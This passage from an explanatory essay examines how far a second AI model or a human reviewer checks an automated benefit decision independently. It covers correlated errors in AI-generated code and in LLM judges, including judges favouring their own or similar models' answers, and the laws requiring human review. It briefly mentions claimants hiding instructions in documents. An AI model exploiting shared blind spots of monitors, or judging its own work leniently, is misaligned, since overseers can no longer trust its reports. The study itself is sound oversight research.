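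About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and ordinary testing may remove most one-off slips and leave behind the misconceptions that people share. If that is right, then as the benefit agency fixed the easily found errors in Model A, a growing share of the remaining errors would be ones that B was likely to miss too.

The experiment used one small problem, and Knight and Leveson did not conclude that N-version programming never works. Some supporters of the technique criticised them, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* they accused these critics of misdescribing their work. There is also some evidence that better working methods reduce shared failures. In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) cite a later experiment by Cai and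 colleagues in which better training, a stable specification and a cleaner development process greatly reduced the number of these failures.

### Deliberately different methods

Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the theory to teams that deliberately work in different ways. Each method then has its own hard cases, so the covariance can be negative. Suppose the agency replaced B with a reviewer that missed 5 per cent of errors in the hard files and 15 per cent in the others. Its average miss rate would still be 14 per cent, but it would let through 20 of the 400 errors in the hard files and 27 of the other 180. The total would be 47, compared with 218 for B and 81 if the misses were independent. In *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, Littlewood also concludes that deliberate diversity could in theory do better than independence. Using different methods makes different failures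 likely, but the agency would still have to measure whether the reviewers missed different errors.

Aircraft designers use this idea when they fit instruments that estimate speed or altitude using different physical principles. The nearest equivalent for the benefit agency might be to have B work from a physiotherapist's timed walking test instead of reading the consultant's letter a second time.

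Keeping the developers of two systems apart can also make errors in the requirements harder to find. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against using diverse software in its 777 aircraft because it would have had to restrict communication between software engineers and system engineers, which was an important way of discovering such errors.

People and language models might make different enough mistakes for their programs to work well in pairs. Almeida and colleagues tested this with three old programming-contest problems. They took programs that people had submitted before language models were common, generated others with 14 models, and counted a pair as failing only if both programs failed the same test. For one problem, they compared groups of programs that failed one test in 10,000 on average. If failures were independent, pairing such programs would make failures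 10,000 times rarer.

| Pair | Failures became rarer by a factor of | Implied coincident-failure ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Two human programs | 168 | about 60 |
| Two AI programs | 3,345 | about 3 |
| One human, one AI | 6,342 | about 1.6 |

In some groups, the mixed pairs did even better than they would have if their failures were independent. About three-quarters of the tests on this problem were hard for people, whose programs failed them about 43 per cent of the time. Programs from the commercial models failed the same tests only about 2.5 per cent of the time.

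The results were less favourable to AI on another of the problems. A high proportion of the models' programs failed on almost every test, apparently because they often got the output format wrong, and among the most reliable programs, pairs of human programs did better than pairs of AI ones. Estimates for very reliable programs are also unstable, since a single remaining fault can dominate them. Still, the experiment is encouraging evidence that people and machines can compensate for each other's mistakes. However, the people in it wrote their programs without seeing an AI's answer, which is not how most caseworkers review a report.

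### Coding agents repeat the experiment

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to five AI coding agent systems, including Claude Code and Codex, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the same kind of 200-test screening, and the researchers ran those programs on a million further tests.

Twenty-seven of the programs never failed, but two or more failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. This ratio of 3.7 is much lower than the 1986 figure, but it is misleading because one very bad program failed 10,469 tests. That program's failures account for roughly three-quarters of the expected overlap. Without it, the published figures imply a ratio of about 13.

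The agents' most common mistake was also geometrical. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points form an obtuse triangle, a smaller circle can contain them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agent systems.

The researchers then tried every possible group of three programs and took the majority answer. Single programs failed an average of 387 times per million tests, while groups failed an average of 131 times, and the worst group failed only 419 times. Voting worked well against the very bad program because the other two members of its group could outvote its errors, but it worked badly against shared mistakes because two programs with the same mistake outvote the one that is right. The groups that failed at all averaged about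 416 failures, almost as many as the worst group.

An agency could hold back a refusal whenever any one of three systems disagreed, rather than follow the majority. This would catch errors that a majority vote would let through, but somebody would have to examine more files.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers a much wider range of tasks. Twelve models, including GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-v3.2, wrote programs for 224 contest problems in five programming languages. The researchers discarded programs that failed basic tests. On average, 88 per cent of the remaining programs were fully correct, and taking the majority answer of five programs raised this to 91 per cent. That gain was 44 per cent of what it would have been if the programs had failed independently. When all five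 programs came from the same model, the gain was only 24 per cent of what independence would have produced.

Using different models therefore helped, but changing the programming language made only a modest difference, and changing the instructions made almost none. Programs were also more likely to fail together on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows. Even the best pair of models, at 97 per cent, did not beat the strongest single model, at 98 per cent.

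The researchers also read about 650 faulty programs and found that different failures often had the same cause. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of them relied on totals, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the grid was arranged. Two reviewers can therefore seem more different than they are if the agency compares only which cases they get wrong.

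### Language models as judges

A reviewer at the benefit agency has to judge someone else's answer, which is a different task from writing a program. Early evidence suggested that language models favour their own work. Ghanem reports that Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that models recognised text they had written and scored it more favourably than human annotators did. The bias was stronger in models that were better at recognising their own text. This is a reason not to let A review its own reports, but removing A's name from them would not solve the problem, because A may recognise its own style.

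A judge can also favour another model that makes similar mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) compared nine judges with 39 models. They asked each question in both open-ended and multiple-choice form, so they could compare a judge's score for the open-ended answer with whether the model chose the correct option. They measured similarity by how often two models made the same mistakes, after allowing for chance. All nine judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them.

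*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a judge marks a model's wrong answer as correct if it would have chosen the same answer itself. Each judge in the study overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself for this reason, and some also greatly overestimated models from the same provider. If the benefit agency used B to find out how often A was wrong, the results would leave out the errors that A and B shared. The paper recommends checking each pair of model and judge against answers known to be right.

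Adding judges does not necessarily help. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested panels of judges on LLMBar, a benchmark in which a model must choose the response that better follows an instruction. The correlation between judges' errors was 0.94 to 0.97 in panels of Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 in panels of MiniMax models (1 would mean that the judges always failed together). By the usual formula for averaging correlated measurements, five judges with a correlation of 0.95 provide about as much information as 1.04 independent judges, and five with a correlation of 0.7 provide about as much as 1.3. Mixing model families did not make the errors independent when all the judges had the same instructions.

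Researchers disagree about whether models' errors become more alike as the models improve. Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar errors. Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger models in their study made errors less similar to those of other models, partly because they avoided simple mistakes that several weak models shared. Likewise, the MiniMax judges were stronger and less correlated than the Qwen3 judges.

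These results don't necessarily conflict, because the studies used different tasks and measures, and models can stop making the same mistakes on easy problems while still sharing mistakes on hard ones. None of the studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. An agency choosing a reviewer today can't assume that a better model will be more or less independent of A, so it would have to test the reviewer and A together.

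### After reading the first answer

A reviewer can also lose its independence during the review. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty programs written by five language models, including GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. They chose faults that were fairly hard to detect, then asked the models to write tests that would expose them.

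A model's tests detected about 14 per cent of the faults when it wrote them after the faulty program in the same session, and about 25 per cent when it wrote them in a new session from the task description alone. The model was the same, so the improvement came from hiding the faulty program. Asking the model to reason step by step or to verify its own tests did not remove the disadvantage of seeing the program. Even a deliberately vague task description generally produced better tests than the program did.

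The tests that models wrote after seeing the program were not shorter or less thorough. Many of them ran the faulty part of the program but seem to have treated its wrong output as correct. Using a new session helped, but about three-quarters of the faults still went undetected.

Seeing the machine's answer can affect people in much the same way. In the heart-sound trial, participants abandoned correct first answers after seeing the machine's. Ghanem treats independence as a property of a reviewer and a report together, one that can change with the order in which the reviewer sees things.

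The value of human review depends on whether the person misses the same errors as the machine. A common objection is that people share errors too. The 1986 experiment showed that they do, but it compared people only with other people. Ghanem expects less overlap between people and models, because they learn in different ways. He cites research in which altered images that reliably fooled image classifiers influenced people much less, and only when they had very little time to look.

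That expectation may not hold for every task. In the lung pathology trial, pathologists who agreed with the AI's wrong predictions had usually also been wrong without its help. Slides that were hard for the machine were evidently often hard for them too. A hospital could not have assumed that those pathologists' errors were independent of the system's just because they were human.

### What fixed checks and different models catch

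Fixed-rule checks avoid much of this problem because they don't depend on how a model interprets a case. In software, such a check can reliably detect a program that reads memory it shouldn't, but it won't catch a bad business rule that the program follows correctly. Proof checkers such as Lean have the same limit. Reviews by different models cover a wider range of errors, but less reliably. They are good at catching one-off slips and a particular model's habitual errors, but weak where the task is hard for everyone or the instructions are unclear.

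The table applies this to errors that Model A could make in its report on the benefit claim.

| Error in A's report | Fixed check | Different model |
|---|---|---|
| Records 400 metres but recommends payment | Catches it | Very likely to catch it |
| Gives a distance that is not in the letter | Catches it if the scan is readable | Likely to catch it |
| Treats an old distance as the current one | Can flag a letter with two distances, but not say which is current | Catches it unless it misreads the letter too |
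| Follows guidance that omits "without stopping" | Misses it if its rule came from the guidance | Likely to miss it if it has the same guidance |
| Relies on an accurate letter that is out of date | Can flag the date | Can question the date, but needs new evidence to find the answer |

A crude program that flagged letters with more than one distance could give the agency a lot of protection. It could detect both 400 and 40 in the consultant's sentence without interpreting it, so it could stop the woman from being refused even if A and B had both misread the letter. Somebody would first have to realise that such letters were a problem, perhaps because an earlier claimant had won an appeal.

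In the example with 10,000 files, that program would send all 1,000 hard files to new examiners. The remaining errors would be 18 among the other 9,000 files, plus any that the new examiners missed. The new examiners would also have to examine 600 files on which Model A had been right.

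## When must a person examine the merits?

If the agency flags letters that mention two distances, the woman's file will reach a human examiner, but only because somebody already knew that such letters caused trouble. The agency also needs a rule for claims with problems nobody has discovered yet, and its staff must have enough time to follow it.

### Five criteria

Ghanem offers five criteria for deciding how much a machine may do without a person. He wrote them for software security, where a machine might block suspicious traffic or install a patch, but they also suit benefit decisions.

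| Criterion | Question | Refusing the disability benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence | How much harm would a mistake do? | A disabled person goes without money she is owed |
| Reversibility | Can anyone undo the mistake, and how quickly? | The agency can pay arrears later, but the claimant may already have fallen into debt |
| Time-criticality | Is there enough time for a competent person to review the decision? | Yes, since nobody needs a refusal within seconds |
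| Verifiability | Can something independent of the machine check the answer? | Yes for the distance in the letter, but not for how to treat pain that varies |
| Adversarial exposure | Could an opponent manipulate what the machine reads? | A claimant could send a forged letter or hide instructions in a document |

He considers reversibility the most important factor. Under his rule, a machine may act entirely alone only if people can quickly undo what it does, a mistake would do little harm, an independent check exists, and opponents have little chance to interfere. If a mistake would be serious or hard to undo, and there is time for a review, a person must approve the action after forming their own view. If a mistake would be serious and nothing independent can check the answer, the machine may only advise.

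Under these criteria, a caseworker would have to open the woman's file and form a view before refusing her. For the claimant whose pain flares up, Model A could summarise the evidence, but a person would have to make the decision.

The term "time-critical" is easy to misuse. If a bank has a second to stop a suspicious card payment, nobody can review the decision first. Ghanem would either let the machine act within limits a person set in advance or not automate the decision at all. A caseworker with 90 seconds for each claim is also short of time, but the claim could wait until tomorrow. She is rushed only because her employer gave her too many claims.

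Ghanem leaves the thresholds for "low" and "high" to a named person who is accountable for the system. At the benefit agency, that person might also manage a budget, and would save money by classifying refusals as low-consequence. This is a good reason for legislatures to set at least some of the thresholds themselves.

### Where legal criteria differ

Under German administrative law, an authority may issue a fully automated decision only if legislation permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment, according to the text in LexMea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*. Discretion here means a choice between lawful outcomes, and a margin of assessment means some freedom to judge whether a vague legal term applies. Ghanem's five criteria do not include discretion, although it affects whether an answer can be verified.

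Canada's federal government instead bases the required level of human involvement on a decision's likely effects. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, as it stood in April 2024, sorts decisions into four levels by how severe, reversible and lasting their effects are likely to be. A machine may make decisions at the lower two levels without direct human involvement. At the upper two, people must intervene at specific points and a person must make the final decision. The directive also covers systems that assist an officer who makes the final decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, so an agency cannot avoid the directive just by adding an officer's signature.

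The two approaches can lead to opposite results. A claimant who can always walk 80 metres must fail the 50-metre test, so the German approach would let a machine refuse her if legislation permitted it. Canada's directive would require a person if losing the benefit had a severe or lasting effect. Conversely, a small discretionary grant might need a person in Germany but not in Canada.

There is a good case for combining the two criteria, because serious decisions need protection against mistakes even when the rule is mechanical, and discretionary ones need someone with the authority to choose even when little money is at stake. But discretion does not always require a fresh choice. If people only have to set the system's requirements, as Ghanem proposes, a senior official could decide once how the 50-metre rule applies to pain that varies, and a machine could then follow that ruling. Supporters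 of individual justice would object that the next claimant's pain may vary in a way the official did not consider.

The legal researcher Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, focuses more on who does the reviewing. She wants organisations to set and assess standards for reviewers' competence, knowledge and moral character, because an unsuitable reviewer can add new biases to the machine's mistakes. Her criteria fill a gap in Ghanem's list of decision properties, though he separately requires competence. Moral character is much harder to test than a skill such as reading a medical letter.

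### Dismissals in California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026. From 1 July 2027, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies "primarily" on a system's output must direct a person to corroborate the decision, and may not use the output if that person cannot corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) does not define "primarily".

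The reviewer may corroborate the decision with other evidence, such as witness interviews or the employee's work, or may instead use "data that was collected or used to produce the ADS [automated decision system] output". Suppose a warehouse system recommends dismissing a worker whose scanner was idle for 90 minutes. Her manager could confirm the recommendation after checking only the scanner log, even though an interview might have revealed that she was helping an injured colleague. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) criticises the law for letting a person check the machine with "the machine's own numbers".

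That weakness matters less when the machine has misread good evidence. If the same wording applied to the benefit claim, the data that produced Model A's output would include the consultant's letter, where a caseworker could find the figure of 40. But the instruction to "corroborate" might encourage her to look for 400 and stop when she found it. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, an earlier version of the bill required the reviewer to conduct "an independent investigation", which avoided both problems.

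Under the act, once someone has shown that the employer used an automated system to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules on corroboration and notice. This resembles Colorado's presumption, though the act's penalty is only $500 per violation. SmarterArticles reports that workers cannot sue under the act, so they depend on the state's Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor to enforce it.

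### Medical denials

California's SB 1120 is stricter about medical care. It has been in effect since 1 January 2025, according to Cohen Healthcare Law Group's *California’s “Physicians Make Decisions Act” Regulates the Use of AI*. An AI tool may not deny, delay or modify care on the ground of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the relevant clinical issues may do so, although an insurer's other staff may approve requests. The text in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024) requires the clinician to consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's medical history where applicable, and the patient's individual circumstances.

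Specifying the evidence is important because requiring a licence does not ensure that the reviewer reads the file. Doctors signed denials in batches at Cigna, for example. SB 1120 also requires the insurer to give the treating provider the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for a denial, so the provider can argue the case to that person.

The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), which took effect after 30 June 2026, applies when a health insurer plans to deny a claim or refuse to authorise treatment because it considers the care medically unnecessary. The insurer's medical director must first "individually review" the denial, using independent medical judgement and not relying solely on recommendations from any other source.

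The law never mentions AI, although Arizona Medical Association's *Keeping Healthcare Human* (2026) presents it as protection against AI. An earlier version would have banned AI denials, according to a summary from the Arizona House of Representatives. The final version is better in one respect, because it bars a director from signing a recommendation unread, whether it comes from a nurse or a machine. But it lets AI draft every denial and, unlike SB 1120, does not list the evidence that the director must consider.

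### Complaints and biometric matches in the EU

The Digital Services Act has applied to all online intermediaries in the EU since 17 February 2024, according to European Sources Online. Article 20 of the Act covers complaints about online platforms' decisions. A platform may remove a post by machine. If the person who posted it complains, suitably qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint, and the platform may not leave it entirely to a machine, according to the text of Article 20(6) in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*.

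People have at least six months to complain, free of charge. Someone who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. The wording does not clearly require a qualified person to examine each complaint, since one employee can supervise a process that handles thousands of them. But a platform whose supervisor never looked at any complaints would have trouble showing that its decisions were not solely automated.

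Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is mainly a rule about design. It requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. The article includes no general duty to examine each case before a decision takes effect. The benefit agency could give its caseworker an effective override button without ever requiring her to use it, although data protection law might separately require her involvement.

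The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, for example by their faces. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The recital explaining the rule, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, justifies it by the serious consequences of a wrong match. It also allows one of the two people to be the system's operator. Two people comparing the same blurred photographs may make the same mistake, so the second check could add less protection than it appears to. EU or national lawmakers may waive the requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider two checks disproportionate.

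These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. The duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028. Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) also lists an August 2030 date under a separate rule for systems that are intended for public authorities and were on the market before the main duties apply.

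### 208 reviewers

None of these provisions sets a minimum time per case or a minimum number of reviewers for a given caseload. Suppose an agency must have a person review all 10,000 decisions it makes each day. At ten minutes each, the reviews take about 1,667 hours, a full day's work for about 208 people on eight-hour shifts. At four seconds each, the time Bock's complaint was open, they take about 11 hours, which two people could finish in one shift.

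Both agencies could report that a person had reviewed every decision. If the rule does not say what the reviewer must examine, the budget will probably determine what "review" means. An agency with 20 reviewers has 160 working hours a day, or about 58 seconds for each decision, even if nobody takes a break. It can hire more people, let a backlog grow or tell its staff to work faster, which costs the least.

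Deadlines give an insurer with too few doctors more reason to skimp on the review. Under SB 1120, an insurer must usually decide within five business days of receiving the information it needs, and within 72 hours if the patient faces an imminent and serious threat to their health. These limits protect patients, but a regulator can prove that an insurer missed a deadline far more easily than it can prove that a doctor did not think about the case.

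Arizona's law raises the same problem on a smaller scale. If an insurer had one medical director and 200 proposed denials a day, ten-minute reviews would take more than 33 hours. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, complains that nobody says exactly who the overseer is. She writes that many companies use senior staff they had let go, who now work as contractors, often at a higher rate. The higher rate gives a company a reason to buy fewer hours of review.

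Before reading any case files, a regulator could calculate whether an agency's reviewers have enough time to do their job. It would need the number of decisions, the number of reviewers, the hours they spend reviewing, and a tested estimate of how long a competent person takes to read a typical case. If the available time were far too short, the agency could not be reviewing most cases properly, whatever its written procedures required. Ghanem concludes that an operator without adequate time, information or competence should not count as oversight.

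He also proposes that, at high volume, auditing a sample of a machine's decisions would catch more errors than having someone approve each one. This hypothesis is untested, and sampling would not always catch more. Suppose the 10,000 decisions contain 580 errors, as in the earlier example with Model A. With 160 hours between them, 20 reviewers could spend ten minutes on each of 960 randomly chosen cases. They would see about 56 errors and, if they caught 60 per cent, correct about 33. Glancing at all 10,000 cases would do better if it caught more than about 6 per cent of errors. Anthropic's testers caught more than that overall but slightly less late in long sessions, so either method could catch more errors.

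The sample also helps the agency find out why the machine went wrong, because a reviewer who reads a file properly can identify the cause. In the earlier example, about two-thirds of the errors came from letters that mention past and present abilities. The agency could notice this from 33 corrected cases and hold back every such letter. But nobody would have looked at most of the 10,000 claimants' files that day, which matters if each claimant was entitled to a review.

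### Every decision, refusals or appeals

If the agency cannot examine everything carefully, it can require a person to examine only refusals, or only decisions that somebody appeals. To compare these designs, suppose that 3,000 of the 10,000 decisions are refusals, of which 350 are wrong, and that the other 230 errors are payments to people who do not qualify. A ten-minute review again corrects 60 per cent of the errors. One in ten refused claimants appeals, each appeal takes an hour, and the appeal reviewers correct every error they see. The table ignores correct decisions that reviewers wrongly change.

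| When a person reviews | Cases | Hours | Wrong refusals corrected | Wrong payments corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before every decision takes effect | 10,000 | 1,667 | 210 | 138 |
| Before refusals only | 3,000 | 500 | 210 | 0 |
| On appeal | 300 | 300 | 35 | 0 |

Reviewing every decision before it takes effect gives everyone some protection, including taxpayers and other people who have no part in the claim. It fails people when the reviewer overlooks an error in their case, which may happen often if reviewers have to work through thousands of easy approvals to reach the difficult refusals. It also makes people with sound claims wait for their money.

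Reviewing only refusals protects people who are wrongly refused as well as reviewing every decision does, with less than a third of the work. If the agency kept all 208 reviewers, they could spend more than half an hour on each refusal. The insurance laws and SB 947 both take this approach. SB 947 covers dismissals and discipline, but not a system's decision to pass over a worker for promotion. Because refusing a request then takes more work than approving it, an insurer may approve some borderline requests it would otherwise have refused. Many patients would welcome that, but it would increase spending on treatment.

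However, a rule for adverse decisions needs a definition of "adverse". An agency that awards the woman half the benefit she is owed, or leaves her claim unanswered for a year, has not refused the claim. SB 1120 also covers care that an insurer modifies or delays, whereas Arizona's law covers only denials.

A decision that favours one person can also harm another. If a child protection system wrongly recommends closing a case, closing it may please the parents but leave the child in danger. The AI Act's rule on biometric identification requires two people to check a match before anyone acts on it, but it doesn't require anyone to check when the system fails to recognise a face. If a wrong approval could seriously injure someone, the agency should treat the approval as adverse to that person.

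Review on appeal protects people who know that something is wrong and can challenge it. An appeal reviewer has advantages over the caseworker. The woman can explain that the 400 metres dates from before her operation, or send a new letter that was not in Model A's input. If people tend to appeal when they have been wronged, appealed decisions are also more likely than ordinary ones to contain mistakes, which may help reviewers stay alert.

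But in the example, 315 of the 350 people whom the agency wrongly refused never appeal. Some will not understand the letter, and others will be too ill or will assume that the computer was right. Levitina warns that an organisation may read its legal duties narrowly and never disclose that it used a machine, in which case people cannot challenge the machine's use. SB 947 requires employers, when they announce the decision, to tell workers about the system and name a person to contact, but it gives workers no right to a second review.

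An appeal may also come too late. A successful appeal can restore a post or pay arrears, but it cannot undo months of tumour growth. Reversibility is therefore a better guide than severity alone to whether appeals are enough. If most people never appeal, the agency should not treat a refusal as reversible just because its rules allow appeals.

For serious refusals, the best of these designs seems to be reviewing the decision before it takes effect and then allowing an appeal. The earlier review covers people who would never have complained, and the appeal brings in evidence missing from the file. Levitina argues that the final arbiter of an automated decision cannot logically be another layer of automation. That does not follow from logic alone, because a separate machine might catch the error, but a right to human intervention would mean little if the claimant could reach only machines.

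### Letting a machine choose the cases

The agency could reduce the work further by letting Model B decide which cases people see. In the earlier example, B detected 362 of Model A's 580 errors. Suppose it also wrongly objects to 5 per cent of the 9,420 correct decisions, or 471 of them. People would then examine 833 cases in about 139 hours, a day's work for about 17 reviewers instead of 208. If they again corrected 60 per cent of the errors they saw, they would fix about 217. That is over 60 per cent of the 348 they would fix by reviewing everything, with about 8 per cent of the work.

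The objection is that no human reviewer sees the other 218 errors, because B passes those cases. A careful reviewer might have noticed any of them. The risk is also very unequal, since 200 of the 218 are in files with the kind of letter that is hard for both models.

Examining a random sample of the cases B passed would at least reveal the problem. If people examined one in 20, they would read about 458 more files, which would take 76 hours. Those files would contain about 11 of A's errors on average, ten of them involving the difficult letters, and the reviewers would probably notice several. The agency should mix these files with the ones B flagged and hide which are which, so that reviewers do not assume a case is sound because B passed it. It would still have to reopen similar cases to help people whose files were not in the sample.

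Another safeguard is to let machines approve payments on their own but send every refusal to a person, as in the insurance laws. In the benefit example, that takes 500 hours. A and B might still pay some people who do not qualify, but they could not refuse the woman without a person opening her file. If B also chose which refusals a person saw, the refusals it let through would be solely automated decisions under the UK criteria, however well B had performed in tests.

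Disagreement between machines is also a poor way to find cases that call for discretion. If A and B both record that the claimant whose pain flares up can walk 70 metres on most days, and both recommend refusal, B will not refer her claim to a person. Neither has misread anything, and a third model might well agree with them. To get her claim to a person, the agency would have to flag every file that describes a varying condition, whether or not the machines agreed.
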